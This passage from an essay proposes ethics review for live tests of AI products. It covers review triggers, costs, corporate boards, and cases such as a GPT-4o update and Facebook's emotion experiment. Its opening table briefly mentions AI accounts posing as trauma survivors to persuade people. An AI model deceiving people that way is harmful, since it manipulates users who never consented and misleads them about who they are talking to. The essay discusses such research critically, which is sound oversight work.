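| Vulnerable groups | A companion feature popular with teenagers | Every large test includes some vulnerable people |
| Deception | AI accounts that pose as trauma survivors | It misses changes that are honest but harmful |
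| Irreversible effects | An agent with access to live databases | Lasting effects on beliefs or skills are hard to predict |

Foreseeable harm is the most important trigger for review, and it needs a low threshold. It would have triggered a review of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI's own testers had doubts about. The trigger would be useless if the team that wants to launch the model also decided what is foreseeable. A written objection from any qualified tester should be enough to start a review.

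The trigger for vulnerable groups, by contrast, is too broad. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so even a treatment group of 25,600 people would include about 18 of them. If their presence alone required a review, the board would have to review every test. It makes more sense to require review when a change affects the conversations in which these people are at risk. That would include changes to the model's warmth, memory or willingness to disagree, but not a new colour scheme.

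Under these triggers, the Claude Code plan test would probably need only a notice and a way to opt out. Facebook's experiment would have gone to a board because it deliberately changed the emotional content people saw, and some of those people were bound to be depressed. The board might well have approved it, with a promise from Facebook to debrief users.

When a board does review a test, it can use the conditions for doing without consent that the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst gives in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Hurst says the risk should be low, the knowledge should be worthwhile and impossible to get any other way, participants should be debriefed, and someone who can speak for the community should agree. Reddit's moderators could have spoken for theirs, and they have said they would have refused. ChatGPT's users have no such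 representatives, so an AI company would have to find some, perhaps among patient groups or teachers.

If a company runs 10,000 tests a year and five people spend two hours reviewing each one, review takes 100,000 hours, or about 55 full-time staff. If the triggers select only 1% of tests for review, it takes 1,000 hours, or just over half of one person's year. The delay can matter more than the staff time. If an update would prevent 500 dangerous answers a week, 1,500 of them would occur during a three-week review. A board should therefore be able to approve urgent safety fixes within a day or two and check them more thoroughly once they are running.

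Companies' own review boards are a reasonable compromise between no review and the full federal system. In October 2014, after the outcry over its experiment, Facebook announced that a panel of senior staff would review research on sensitive subjects or particular groups of people. Such a panel understands the product and can respond quickly, but its members work for a company that wants to launch the product, and they share its way of thinking. Meyer considers outside members one of the main strengths of university boards, although one person often serves as both the outsider and the non-scientist. Companies could include several outsiders and have them sign confidentiality agreements.

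A corporate board also needs the power to stop a test. Zurich's committee gave sensible advice, and the researchers ignored it. Even university boards, which can refuse approval, almost never check whether researchers follow the approved plan. An AI company could do better with little extra work, because its testing platform already records who gets which version and for how long. The platform could block any test that lacks approval and stop any test that exceeds its agreed size or length.

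Nobody knows which kind of board works best. Meyer suggests trying several structures and sets of rules and measuring how their results compare with having no board, though she doubts anyone will do it. A company could at least record what its board predicted about each test and later check who was harmed. It would then learn whether the board was blocking harmless tests or approving dangerous ones.
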